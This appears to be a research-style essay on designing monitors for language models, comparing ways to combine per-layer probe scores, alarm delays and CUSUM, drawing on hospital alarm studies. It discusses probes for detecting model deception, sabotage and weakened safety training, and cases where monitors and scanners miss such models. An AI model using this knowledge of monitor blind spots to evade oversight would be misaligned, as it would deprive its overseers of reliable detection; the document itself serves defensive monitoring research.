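| Highest level held for four layers in a row | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weights that training might find: mean of layers 5–8 minus half the mean of layers 2–4 | −0.28 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The maximum ranks the transient error above the persistent one, so any threshold that catches the persistent error also flags the transient one. The maximum is also sensitive to noise. If one faulty layer scores 0.9 and the others 0.1, the maximum is 0.9 but the mean is only 0.2, and each extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm. Still, the maximum suits an operator who wants to know about every wrong internal state, such as an engineer about to compress the model.

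The mean ranks the two errors correctly, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. This works because the transient error lasts for only a few layers. If the model had corrected it after layer 6, with scores of 0.2, then 0.9 five times, then 0.1 and 0.0, the mean would be 0.6, almost as high as for the persistent error. Deng's largest models dropped the wrong answer early enough, on average, that many later layers could pull the mean down, but the Qwen model that wrote arithmetic signs dropped it only near the end. If a probe's scores stayed high that long, averaging would hardly help.

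The mean also gives the late persistent error only 0.30, so no threshold on the mean can catch that error and ignore the transient one. Requiring a run of consecutive layers has the same weakness. With a run of three layers, the transient and persistent errors both score 0.8, and with four the transient error drops to 0.4. The run has to be longer than most transient errors, but the rule then misses errors that start near the last layer.

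Learned weights can be negative, so a high score in the middle layers can lower the combined score. With the weights in the last row, a clean run that scores 0.1 at every layer gets a combined score of 0.05. Both kinds of persistent error score far above that, and the transient error scores below it. Training will produce such weights only if the data include transient errors labelled as needing no alarm. If the data contain only persistent errors and clean runs, middle-layer scores will probably get positive weights, because a high score there is evidence of an error.

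### Waiting for the last layer costs almost nothing

A monitor could fire as soon as one layer's score crosses the threshold, but this would save very little time. Suppose a 32-layer model writes 50 tokens per second. Each token takes 20 milliseconds, so waiting from layer 16 to layer 32 delays the alarm by about 10 milliseconds. The model can't act on the error in the meantime, because its text and commands come only from the last layer. Waiting for another 100 tokens, however, would take two seconds, and an agent could delete a file in that time.

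An early alarm is useful only if the system responds by changing the activations partway through the network or stopping the computation to save resources. In any other system, the monitor can store one score per layer and combine the scores after the last layer finishes. It can therefore wait for the last layer and still use the earlier scores, and the operator can choose the combining rule on accuracy alone.

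A correction in the upper layers may not remove the error completely. Attention at each layer reads the vectors that earlier tokens had at the same depth, so a wrong middle-layer vector remains available to later tokens even after higher layers have fixed the answer. The error could resurface a few words later. Deng's tests used mostly one-word answers, so they can't show how often this happens.

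### Signals that fade before the last layer

Reading only the late layers worked well in the example, but real probes often lose accuracy there. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the deceptive arguments from the honest ones. The probes' accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers and declined slightly after that.

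The probes read the final token, after the model had written the whole deceptive argument, so the decline can't mean that the model had abandoned the deception. The signal may become harder to read as the last layers prepare the next token. A falling score alone therefore doesn't show that a model has corrected an error. For comparison, an operator can plot the average score of known persistent errors at each layer. If that average falls in the last third of the network, the score for a single case has to fall faster than the average before the drop suggests a correction.

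Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much a poor choice of layer lowers accuracy. They trained linear probes to tell factual from false answers in three datasets, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The average AUROC was 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer. If the scores for factual and false answers followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 90% of false answers would also flag about 25% of factual ones at the last layer and about 14% at the best layer.

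The best layer also depends on the model. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, trained a separate probe for many combinations of layer and token. On questions about films, the strongest signals were in the middle layers of a Llama and a Mistral model but in the final layers of a Qwen model. When they used Mistral's best combination for the other two models, the AUROC was about 7 points lower than with each model's best combination. Part of that drop comes from the choice of token, because Mistral's signal was strongest near the start of the answer and the other models' signals were strongest near the end.

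Even within one model, the best depth can vary with the kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes at two depths of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. These are the AUROCs of their logistic probe:

| What the model lied about | 20% of depth | 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
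| The answer to a question, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it had hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score lies lower than honest answers. The researchers had trained it on other kinds of lie, so the table reflects both how well the probe transferred and where the signal was. In the third row, the deeper layer still held the information, since probes trained on the same kind of lie, using the tokens of a follow-up question, reached AUROCs of 0.75 at the early layer and 0.82 at the deeper one.

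Averaging carries this risk too. If one layer ranks a new kind of lie correctly and another ranks it backwards, their scores partly cancel. An average that works well on the training errors may then do worse on new ones than its best layer alone.

### Averaging every layer

It is hard to tell from most studies whether a gain comes from reading more layers or from combining them better, because both change at once. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, separated the two by testing several combining rules on the same layer scores. At the last token of the prompt, they trained a logistic probe on the output of every attention head and kept the best head in each layer. Each of these probes gives the log-odds L that a statement is false. In a model with m layers, HalluTracer's score is their mean:

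score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

They compared this with the single layer that separated true from false statements best in the training data, and with Fisher's linear discriminant, which picks the weights that give the largest d′:

weights = C⁻¹Δ

Δ lists how much higher the average score of false statements is at each layer, and C is the covariance matrix of the layer scores within each class. The formula gives more weight to layers with a large difference and discounts noise that several layers share.

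The researchers tested all three rules in 18 conditions, made up of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of true and false statements:

| Rule | Average d′ | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer in training | 1.90 | 87.5% |
| Fisher weights | 2.17 | 89.6% |
| Mean of all layers | 2.11 | 89.7% |

Averaging scores across layers gave a higher AUROC than using a single layer in every condition, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. The largest gains were all on one set of statements, for which the best layer was often hard to identify. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, each of five training splits of that set led to a different layer. Unlucky layer choices can't explain all of the improvement, because averaging also did better where all five splits led to the same layer. Using Fisher weights instead of a simple mean changed AUROC by at most 0.72 points.

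The researchers also averaged subsets of the layers. Averaging eight evenly spaced layers instead of two raised the AUROC in all nine conditions they tried, and using every layer did at least as well as using eight. For these probes, averaging all the layers also beat averaging only the first or second half of the network each time. Replacing the mean with the median, or dropping the most extreme 10% of layers, changed the AUROC by at most 0.3 points.

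Guo and colleagues focus on AUROC and don't report detection rates at a low false-alarm rate. We can estimate these rates from the average d′ values by assuming that scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width. With false alarms on 1% of true statements, the single layer would catch roughly 34% of false ones, the mean 41% and the Fisher weights 44%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because earlier monitors fell well short of such estimates at strict thresholds.

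Averaging helps less when each layer's probe is already good. Lee and colleagues averaged the five layers that scored best in cross-validation, usually adjacent ones, and got an AUROC of 0.954, barely above the best single layer's 0.952. Averaging all the layers gave 0.944. Their probes used a layer's whole vector of about 4,000 numbers, whereas each HalluTracer probe used a single attention head. Lee and colleagues' single-layer scores were therefore probably less noisy, so averaging had less noise to remove.

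With a five-layer average, the operator doesn't have to guess where the signal is. At a detection rate of 90%, the average raised 15–20% fewer false alarms than a fixed middle layer. But the answers in this study came from the datasets. In a small test on answers that a Qwen model wrote itself, the main direction that separated the dataset answers did no better than chance (AUROC 0.48).

An operator who wants to set the threshold by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed errors also has to convert the mean into a probability. Adding log-odds is correct for independent evidence, but neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, and a plain mean doesn't correct for the overlap. HalluTracer therefore fits one more logistic curve, which turns the mean into a probability without changing the ranking of the cases.

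### When learned weights could help more

A model with two layers shows why the Fisher weights added so little. Suppose that the scores of both layers have a standard deviation of 1 and that their noise has a correlation of ρ. If an event raises the middle layer's score by a and the late layer's by b, the best possible weights give

d′² = (a + b)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (b − a)² / (2(1 − ρ))

The term with a + b is what the plain mean achieves, and the term with b − a is what weighting can add by using the difference between the layers. Weighting adds almost nothing when both layers respond about equally to the event. With a = 1.8, b = 2 and ρ = 0.6, for example, d′ is 2 for the late layer alone, 2.12 for the mean and 2.14 for the best weights.

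Real networks have many layers with unequal noise. Guo and colleagues found that differences between layers carried information about truth, but most of it overlapped with the mean. They estimate that the best weights would give a d′ only 1.02 to 1.12 times that of the mean. If they ignore the overlap, the ratio rises to between 1.33 and 4.93.

Weights also have to be estimated from data. For m layers, the Fisher formula needs m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 406 for a 28-layer model. When the researchers used only a sixteenth of the training data, the Fisher score's AUROC was 0.2 to 9.2 points below the mean's. Adjusting the covariance estimates towards a simpler pattern kept it within 0.58 points of the mean's, but they used the test results to choose how strongly to adjust the estimates.

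These results don't show how averaging treats a transient error. In the 18 conditions, the labels recorded whether a statement in the prompt was true, so the model had no answer of its own to correct. On TruthfulQA, HalluTracer's AUROC was between 71% and 81%, and the labels recorded whether the model's own answer contained a factual error. But a correct answer got the same label whether the middle layers had been right or wrong.

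The two-layer formula gives a very different result when the task is to tell persistent errors from transient ones. In the eight-layer example, the persistent error scores lower than the transient one in the middle layers and higher in the late layers, so a is negative. With invented values of a = −0.5, b = 1.5 and ρ = 0.6, the mean has a d′ of only 0.56, compared with 1.5 for the late layer alone and 2.30 for the best weights. Averaging cancels part of the signal that the operator needs whenever the difference between persistent and transient errors has opposite signs in the two layers.

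Guo and colleagues tested features that could detect such a pattern, including the slope of the scores across layers and the gap between the late and middle layers. A classifier with these features gained at most 0.6 AUROC points over the mean. This result is only weak evidence against using the features here, because the labels did not train the classifier to separate corrected errors from the rest.

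### Probes that read the layers jointly

A more flexible probe can learn patterns across layers from the activations, without first reducing each layer to a score. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues compress the vector at each layer to 128 numbers and feed them, in layer order, into a small transformer. The transformer could in principle learn that a signal that rises and then disappears is harmless. In tests on five models, the probe's AUROC was 0.1 to 2.5 points above that of a linear probe on the last layer.

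The last layer is a weak baseline. When Lee and colleagues retrained this probe on their own data, it scored 0.928, better than their last-layer probe but worse than a linear probe on the middle layer. Their data consisted of supplied answers, whereas Suresh and colleagues designed the method for answers that the model writes. Suresh and colleagues also report that it beat single-layer probes on questions from outside the training domains, and performance on such questions may matter more in use.

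Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the whole grid of layers and tokens as an image. Their detector, ACT-ViT, shrinks the grid by keeping the largest value of each activation within a band of neighbouring layers, then passes the result to a small vision transformer. The shrinking step discards the order of layers within a band but can preserve a brief peak, so the transformer would have to use later bands to detect that the model had corrected its error. ACT-ViT beat single-position probes across 15 combinations of model and dataset. It scores an answer in about 10 microseconds, so computing time is no reason to avoid such a design.

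Averaging the scores of separate probes, one per layer, often detected sabotage nearly as well as a joint probe that reads all the layers together. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Their simplest detector trains a linear probe at each layer and averages the scores of those with a training loss below 0.6. A probe that always predicts 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so this rule drops the layers where the probe learned almost nothing. On most of the larger models, the detector's AUROC was within 0.05 of the AUROCs of two joint probes.

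Kimi K3 was the exception: the linear average scored 0.89 and both joint probes scored 0.98. About half of that gain came from more flexible probes at each layer rather than from reading the layers jointly, since an average of small neural networks, one per layer, reached 0.94. The joint probes also read many tokens where the averages read one, which may account for some of the rest. The study counted every step after the sabotage began as a real event, so it doesn't test transient errors either. The researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

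### Cases that no layer reveals

Reading more layers can't help if the probe's measure misses the signal at every layer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that checks whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. The scanner measures how many standard deviations separate the activations for harmful and harmless requests, and passes a model if the separation at the best layer exceeds 3.5. Two altered models passed, although they complied with almost all of 20 harmful requests.

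Messenger then measured the distance at every layer from 20% to 90% of depth. In the altered Llama, it never fell below 4.0. In the altered Gemma, it fell to 3.12 at one early layer, but it also fell to 3.21 at the same layer in the unaltered Gemma. Because a small distance is the warning sign, taking the lowest value across layers is like taking the highest error score. That rule would have caught the altered Gemma, but it would also have raised a false alarm on the unaltered one.

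A different measurement did help with Gemma. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated, and the scanner could detect this by comparing it with the original model's direction. The scanner missed the altered Llama even with this check. Messenger's scanner judges whole models instead of single answers, but a monitor for wrong answers could fail in the same way. If the errors it misses look like correct answers at every layer, a new combining rule won't find them, and the operator needs a different probe or a check of the output.

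### An experiment to compare the rules

To find out which rule handles corrected errors best, researchers would need to know which errors the model corrected, without relying on the monitor's own scores. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Give the model a large set of questions with short answers, without planting any errors, and record every layer's score at the token where it answers.
2. Transplant the vectors from several middle layers into a neutral prompt, and record which answer they produce. Together with the model's final answer, this sorts the cases into four groups:

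| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle layers give the right answer** | Clean run | Late persistent error |
| **Middle layers give a wrong answer** | Transient error | Persistent error |

3. Set aside the cases where the transplants give no clear answer, and report how many there are.
4. Train the probes on one set of questions, fit any weights on another, choose the thresholds on a third and test on a fourth. Fit the learned weights twice, once with transient errors labelled as needing no alarm and once with the transient errors left out.
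5. Set each rule's threshold so that it catches the same share of wrong answers, say 80%. Then compare how often each rule fires on transient errors and on clean runs, and how many late persistent errors it misses.

A single AUROC over all the cases would hide most of the differences, as it did in the first section's example. Keeping late persistent errors separate also matters, because a method that averages scores across layers or requires a long run of high-scoring layers could seem excellent at ignoring corrected errors while missing most errors that start late.

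About 200 transient errors would be enough to distinguish a rule that fires on 20% of them from one that fires on 10%. If 5% of right answers contain a transient error, finding 200 would require about 4,000 right answers. Fewer may be enough because every rule scores the same cases.

Comparing the two versions of the learned weights would be most useful. If the version trained with transient errors fires on far fewer of them than the other version, collecting labels for transient errors on each new model is worth the extra work of the transplants. If neither version does better than the mean of the late layers, the operator can use that mean and doesn't need those labels.

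## Requiring a signal to persist before it raises an alarm

Waiting for the last layer takes milliseconds, but a model can correct an error in its written reasoning only over later tokens. To ignore errors that the model corrects, a monitor has to wait to see whether a high score lasts. Hospitals have long done something similar with bedside monitors, which can have an annunciation delay, the time a reading must stay beyond its limit before the alarm sounds. Recorded data suggest that delays of 15 to 40 seconds can remove between a third and two-thirds of alarms, but there is very little evidence about how they affect the few patients in real trouble. For a language model, the delay has to be longer than the operator expects the corrections to take, so it suits only cases where a late alarm is still useful.

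### What longer delays would remove

The largest data set comes from Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*. They recorded the vital signs of 3,430 patients on general wards and calculated how many alarms different settings would have produced. These are the expected alarms per patient per day for low oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen:

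| Delay | Limit 81% | 83% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 25 s | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| 30 s | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 35 s | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 19.8 |
| 40 s | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

At a limit of 85%, raising the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cuts the expected alarms by 44%, but brief drops then raise no alarm, however deep they are. Lowering the limit to 83% and leaving the delay at 20 seconds cuts the expected alarms by 60%, but mild drops then go unreported even if they last a long time.

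Brief alarms were even more common for fast breathing. About 71% of fast-breathing alarms would have lasted 30 seconds or less, and 95% would have ended on their own within two minutes. Welch and colleagues therefore chose a delay of 120 seconds for breathing rate, compared with 30 seconds for oxygen and 5 for heart rate. With their settings for all vital signs, they expected 10.3 alarms per patient per day. Data from a separate hospital gave almost the same total, 10.6, but the match was partly luck because the mix of alarms differed. Blood pressure accounted for 7.6 alarms at that hospital and 1.9 in the main data, while oxygen accounted for 1.3 at that hospital and 3.7 in the main data. The researchers worked for the company that makes the monitor, and they did not check whether any of the suppressed alarms had needed a response.

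Even shorter delays could remove many alarms in intensive care. Görges (2011), in *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care*, reprints a 2009 study in which an observer logged 1,214 alarms over 200 hours. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds, and staff acted on only 23% of them. A 14-second delay would have removed about half of the alarms that staff didn't act on, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. The calculation treats all of these alarms as unnecessary, but some may have been for real problems that staff missed.

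Delays work less well when a monitor takes readings only occasionally. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that an extra 10 seconds of delay would remove up to 42% of the unit's low-oxygen alarms and 55% of its slow-heartbeat alarms, but only 11% of its low-blood-pressure alarms. This is probably because a blood-pressure cuff measures at intervals, so a low reading stands until the next measurement. A monitor that scores an AI agent once per action would have the same problem, because it gets no second reading until the agent acts again.

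Some of the simulated benefits are harder to interpret. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* (Herrick, Passarella and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from 20 infants with chronic lung disease who slept at home with an oxygen monitor. The median infant would have had 23 alarms in eight hours with a 90% oxygen saturation limit and no delay, and fewer than one with an 80% limit and a 15-second delay. But none of the infants had an emergency while on the monitor, so the recordings can't show whether the second setting would have detected one in time.

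Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, simulated alarms on 962 patient records to estimate how many of the remaining alarms were for brief drops in oxygen. They counted a drop as corrected if oxygen returned above the limit within 60 seconds. The share of alarms that were for corrected drops was 70.7% with a 90% limit and a 15-second delay, and 8.5% with an 84% limit and a 45-second delay. Part of this improvement comes from the definition, because with a 45-second delay only drops lasting between 45 and 60 seconds can raise an alarm and still count as corrected. The researchers also warn that longer delays could slow the response to real events.

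### Delays tested in use

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* is much better evidence because the staff actually changed their monitors. Low-priority oxygen alarms that ended by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient-hour. The staff had widened the alarm limits, lengthened the delays and tried a new sensor, so the total doesn't show how much the delay contributed. However, four of the test periods had the same limits, 88% and 97%, and differed only in the sensor and in the delay for low oxygen:

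| | 10-second delay | 20-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Old sensor** | 10 alarms per patient-hour | 6 |
| **New sensor** | 8 | 8 |

The longer delay cut the alarms by 40% with the old sensor and had no effect with the new one. Each figure comes from 30 patient-days over a different period of about a month, with different infants, so chance could explain much of the difference. The test therefore only weakly supports the clear reduction that the simulations predict.

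The unit found no sign of harm. The infants spent half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the changes. That average is a crude measure of safety, because a few long drops in one infant would barely move it. During an hour of direct observation before the changes, 128 of 131 self-ending alarms needed no intervention, which suggests that most of the removed alarms were harmless. Staff trust did not clearly improve. The share who said frequent alarms reduce trust was 84% before and 91% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

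None of these studies measured how much later staff reached a patient who needed help. A 20-second delay postpones every remaining alarm by at least 20 seconds. Nurses in the children's hospital usually took several minutes to respond, so the delay would add relatively little to their usual response time. It would matter more for the alarms that needed action, which they answered in under a minute on average.

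### Adding up scores with CUSUM

An annunciation delay depends only on how long a reading stays beyond the limit. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", also takes account of how high each score is. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. It works as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. At each step, add the new score and subtract a fixed allowance.
3. If the total is below zero, set it to zero.
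4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a limit.

As a formula, steps 2 and 3 are

new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

Suppose that a probe gives each reasoning step a score between 0 and 1, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 1.2. Here are an error that the model soon corrects and one that persists:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief error: score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
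| Brief error: total | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Steady error: score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Steady error: total | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **1.2** |

The brief error never gets beyond 0.8, so it raises no alarm. The steady error has lower scores but reaches the limit at the fourth step. A monitor that fired at any single score above 0.7 would raise an alarm for both errors at the first step.

Stronger signals reach the limit sooner. A constant score of 1.0 takes three steps, and a constant 0.6 takes twelve. A score that stays at or below the allowance never raises an alarm.

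The floor at zero prevents clean steps from delaying the alarm for a later error. Without it, 20 clean steps with a score of 0.1 each would lower the total to −8, and the steady error would then take 31 steps to raise an alarm instead of four.

The best number to add at each step is the logarithm of the score's likelihood ratio. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width σ, with means m₀ for clean steps and m₁ for errors, this logarithm is

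(m₁ − m₀) / σ² × (score − (m₀ + m₁) / 2)

Apart from a constant factor, the monitor should add the score minus an allowance, which is the midpoint between the mean scores for clean steps and errors. If clean steps average 0.2 and errors average 0.8, the allowance should be 0.5.

An allowance that is too low can make the monitor useless. If it were 0.05 in the example, clean steps with a score of 0.1 would each add 0.05 to the total, and an error-free run would raise an alarm at step 24. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, had this problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their score combined repetition in the text with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and a baseline served as the allowance. With a baseline of 0.15, the monitor fired on about 93% of the model's solutions to maths problems. They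 then raised the baseline to 0.41, which was higher than 90% of the scores in successful solutions. After that, about 60% of the solutions it flagged were failures, compared with 38% of all solutions, but the false-alarm rate was still above the intended 5%.

### Runs, windows and moving averages

An operator could also require a run of high scores, as hospital delays do, or a certain number of high scores within a window, or a high moving average. The table shows when each rule would fire on five invented sequences, all of which follow a series of clean steps with a score of 0.1:

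| Rule | Brief error: 0.9, 0.9, then 0.1 | Steady error: 0.8 | Error with dips: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, repeated | Faint error: 0.6 | Two brief errors: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.7 | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 | Never | Step 1 |
| Four such scores in a row | Never | Step 4 | Never | Never | Never |
| Three such scores among the last four | Never | Step 3 | Step 3 | Never | Step 4 |
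| Average of the last four at least 0.65 | Never | Step 4 | Step 4 | Never | Step 4 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, limit 1.2 | Never | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 12 | Step 5 |

None of the four rules that use more than one score raises an alarm for the single brief error. Only the run rule also avoids an alarm when two brief errors occur in quick succession, but it misses a persistent error if the score occasionally dips. The window, average and CUSUM rules can still detect an error despite such dips. CUSUM is also the only rule here that detects the faint error, because its total can grow for as long as necessary, while the other rules use no scores more than four steps old.

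Two corrected errors close together can therefore set off CUSUM. If the model takes at least two clean steps between them, the total returns to zero before the second error. An operator who expects many small errors close together could use a higher limit, or add a rule that resets the total when the model visibly corrects a mistake. Such a rule is risky because small models that changed strategy partway through a solution were wrong more often than those that did not.

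Hospital data show that how long a monitor averages its readings can matter a great deal. *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates* gives reference values for healthy newborns. The highest expected count of drops below 90% oxygen saturation is 47 an hour when the oximeter averages over about 3 seconds, and 16 an hour when it averages over 10 seconds. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* also found more false alarms with shorter time windows. But lengthening an already long average may do little. When Herrick and colleagues used a 90% limit and no delay, averaging over 16 seconds instead of 8 made no significant difference.

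An average also makes a deep, brief drop look shallow, just as averaging over layers can hide an error that appears only in the last few. A window that counts high scores registers each one, but it treats a score of 0.71 the same as one of 0.99. CUSUM uses more of the information in a probe's scores when they are well calibrated. A simple run may be safer when they are poorly calibrated, because it depends only on whether each score crosses the threshold.

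These rules reduce false alarms more when the scores are more independent. If clean steps independently had a 5% chance of a high score, the probability of four high scores in a row would be 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. The same requirement would also reduce detection. If each step of a real error independently had an 80% chance of a high score, the first four steps would all score high only 41% of the time. In practice, neighbouring scores tend to be similar, because a model's activations at one token depend heavily on the tokens before it. A misleading phrase can therefore keep the score high for many steps, so waiting for four high scores adds little evidence.

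### How quickly a monitor can respond

A higher limit makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved how favourable this trade-off can be. For a monitor with a long average time between false alarms,

average delay ≥ ln(average time to a false alarm) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings after an error starts and those before it. It measures how much evidence a typical reading provides after the error starts. CUSUM comes close to this minimum when false alarms are rare, provided it adds the correct log-likelihood ratios.

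If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and successive steps are independent, D equals d′²/2. The shortest possible average delays, in steps, are then:

| d′ per step | One false alarm per 100 steps | One per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles the minimum delay, but halving d′ quadruples it. Improving the probe is therefore usually better than refining the rule that adds up its scores.

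Lorden's bound assumes that the change is permanent, so an alarm on a transient error doesn't count as false. Ignoring transient errors can require a much longer wait. Suppose transient and persistent errors both score 0.8, and the model takes up to ten steps to correct the transient ones. With an allowance of 0.5, a ten-step error brings the total to 3.0. The limit has to be higher than that, so a persistent error can't raise an alarm before the eleventh step. No other rule based on these scores could do better, because both kinds of error score the same until the model corrects the transient one.

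The scores also have to fall when the model corrects the error. If the probe has learned to score every step after the first error as wrong, the total keeps growing after the correction, and the persistence rule only delays an alarm that needs no action.

### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory to language models that make up facts. Itkin used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words. About a third of the answers contained a hallucination. Itkin's detectors read 33 signals for each token, including features of the text and the model's token probabilities, but no activations.

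From these signals, Itkin estimated a D of about 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum average delay is ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of D put it at 1.6. The actual detectors were far slower:

| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token, single threshold | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token, single threshold | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
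| Recurrent network, single threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network passes information from one token to the next, so its score already reflects earlier evidence. Both versions missed more than two-thirds of the onsets and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch the rest. The average delay rises to 56–66 tokens if each miss counts as a delay that lasts until the end of the answer. The two measures can rank detectors differently, because a detector that catches only the easy cases will look fast when misses are left out. The CUSUM version had the shortest delay in the table but caught the smallest share of onsets.

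The fastest detector's delay was 19.3 tokens shorter than the slowest's. Itkin attributes 12.9 of those tokens (about two-thirds) to a better score for each token, 4.5 (less than a quarter) to accumulating scores over time, and 1.9 to the network's use of context, which was within the noise. A CUSUM based on a poor statistical model of the 33 signals had a delay of about 41 tokens, longer than the linear score without any accumulation.

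The weak score also explains most of the remaining gap to the theoretical minimum. Itkin calculates that the recurrent network's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence available per token. Recalibrating the score or adding a signal that measured whether repeated answers contradicted each other made almost no difference. One reason is that hallucinated tokens differed from the others more in the spread of the 33 signals than in the signals' averages, and a running total mainly benefits from a shift in the average. Itkin suggests that probes on internal states might provide a clearer shift, but did not test any.

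Even an 11-token delay is long for this task, because the average hallucinated passage in Itkin's data was only about 11 tokens long. The alarm would often come after the passage had ended. To stop false statements before a user reads them, an operator would have to hold back the text by at least 11 tokens.

One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a lenient limit. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, and if false alarms occurred at random, about 70% of error-free answers of that length would have at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require an average of about 12,000 tokens between them. The theoretical minimum delay would rise only from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens, but real detectors would probably miss even more onsets than they do now.

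### Brief events can be the serious ones

The main objection to waiting is that a signal's duration is a poor guide to how much damage the event can do. At UCSF, for example, a few of the arrhythmias that set off alarms were life-threatening, although most soon stopped by themselves. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, questions whether the 19-second delay in the Görges study would be safe, and suggests that alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing should sound immediately while others wait.

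Some hospitals already make this distinction. The neonatal unit in *A Strategy to Reduce Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms due to Intermittent Enteral Feeding* waited 10 seconds before sounding an alarm for low oxygen, but sounded one for a slow heartbeat as soon as the heart rate fell below the limit. Welch and colleagues likewise chose the shortest delay for extreme heart rates.

Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, tested a more detailed version on recordings from 98 patients who had just left hospital. The required duration got shorter as the reading got worse:

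| Oxygen saturation | Time before an alert |
|---|---|
| 92% or less | 60 minutes |
| 88% or less | 10 minutes |
| 85% or less | 5 minutes |
| 80% or less | 1 minute |

With similar rules for the other vital signs and a filter for faulty readings, the median number of alerts fell from 74 to 5 per patient per day. The filter alone reduced it only to 67. Most of the alerts removed were for mild deviations. Alerts for oxygen of 92% or less fell from an average of 24 a day to 1, while those for 80% or less stayed at just under 2.

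Brief, deep drops could still go unnoticed. The researchers represented each five-minute window by its highest oxygen reading to reduce the effect of movement. A drop to 75% that lasted four minutes would therefore not have shown up in the data, even though the rule called for an alert after one minute.

There is also weak evidence of possible harm. Three patients had a serious medical event during the monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before these events, the simple rule would have raised 17, 22 and 34 alerts, while the duration rules would have raised 0, 3 and 8. It is unclear whether the lost alerts would have helped. Even the simple rule raised fewer alerts for these patients than the median of 74 a day, although their monitors may have been off for part of the time. Three cases are too few to show whether the filter is safe, and Sigvardt and colleagues draw no conclusion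 about its safety.

They also report that Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays*, cut irrelevant alarms by 73% with variable delays instead of fixed ones. This result also came from recorded data.

The hospital rule is difficult to copy for AI monitors because a higher probe score usually means that an error is more likely, not that it would do more damage. An oxygen reading, by contrast, measures severity, since 80% is worse for the patient than 90%. CUSUM responds faster to high scores, so it speeds up alarms for likely errors, even if they are trivial. The operator has to judge severity from something else, such as what the probe is meant to detect or what the model is about to do. It would be reasonable to wait before acting on a possible arithmetic error, but not on a request for help with a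 biological weapon.

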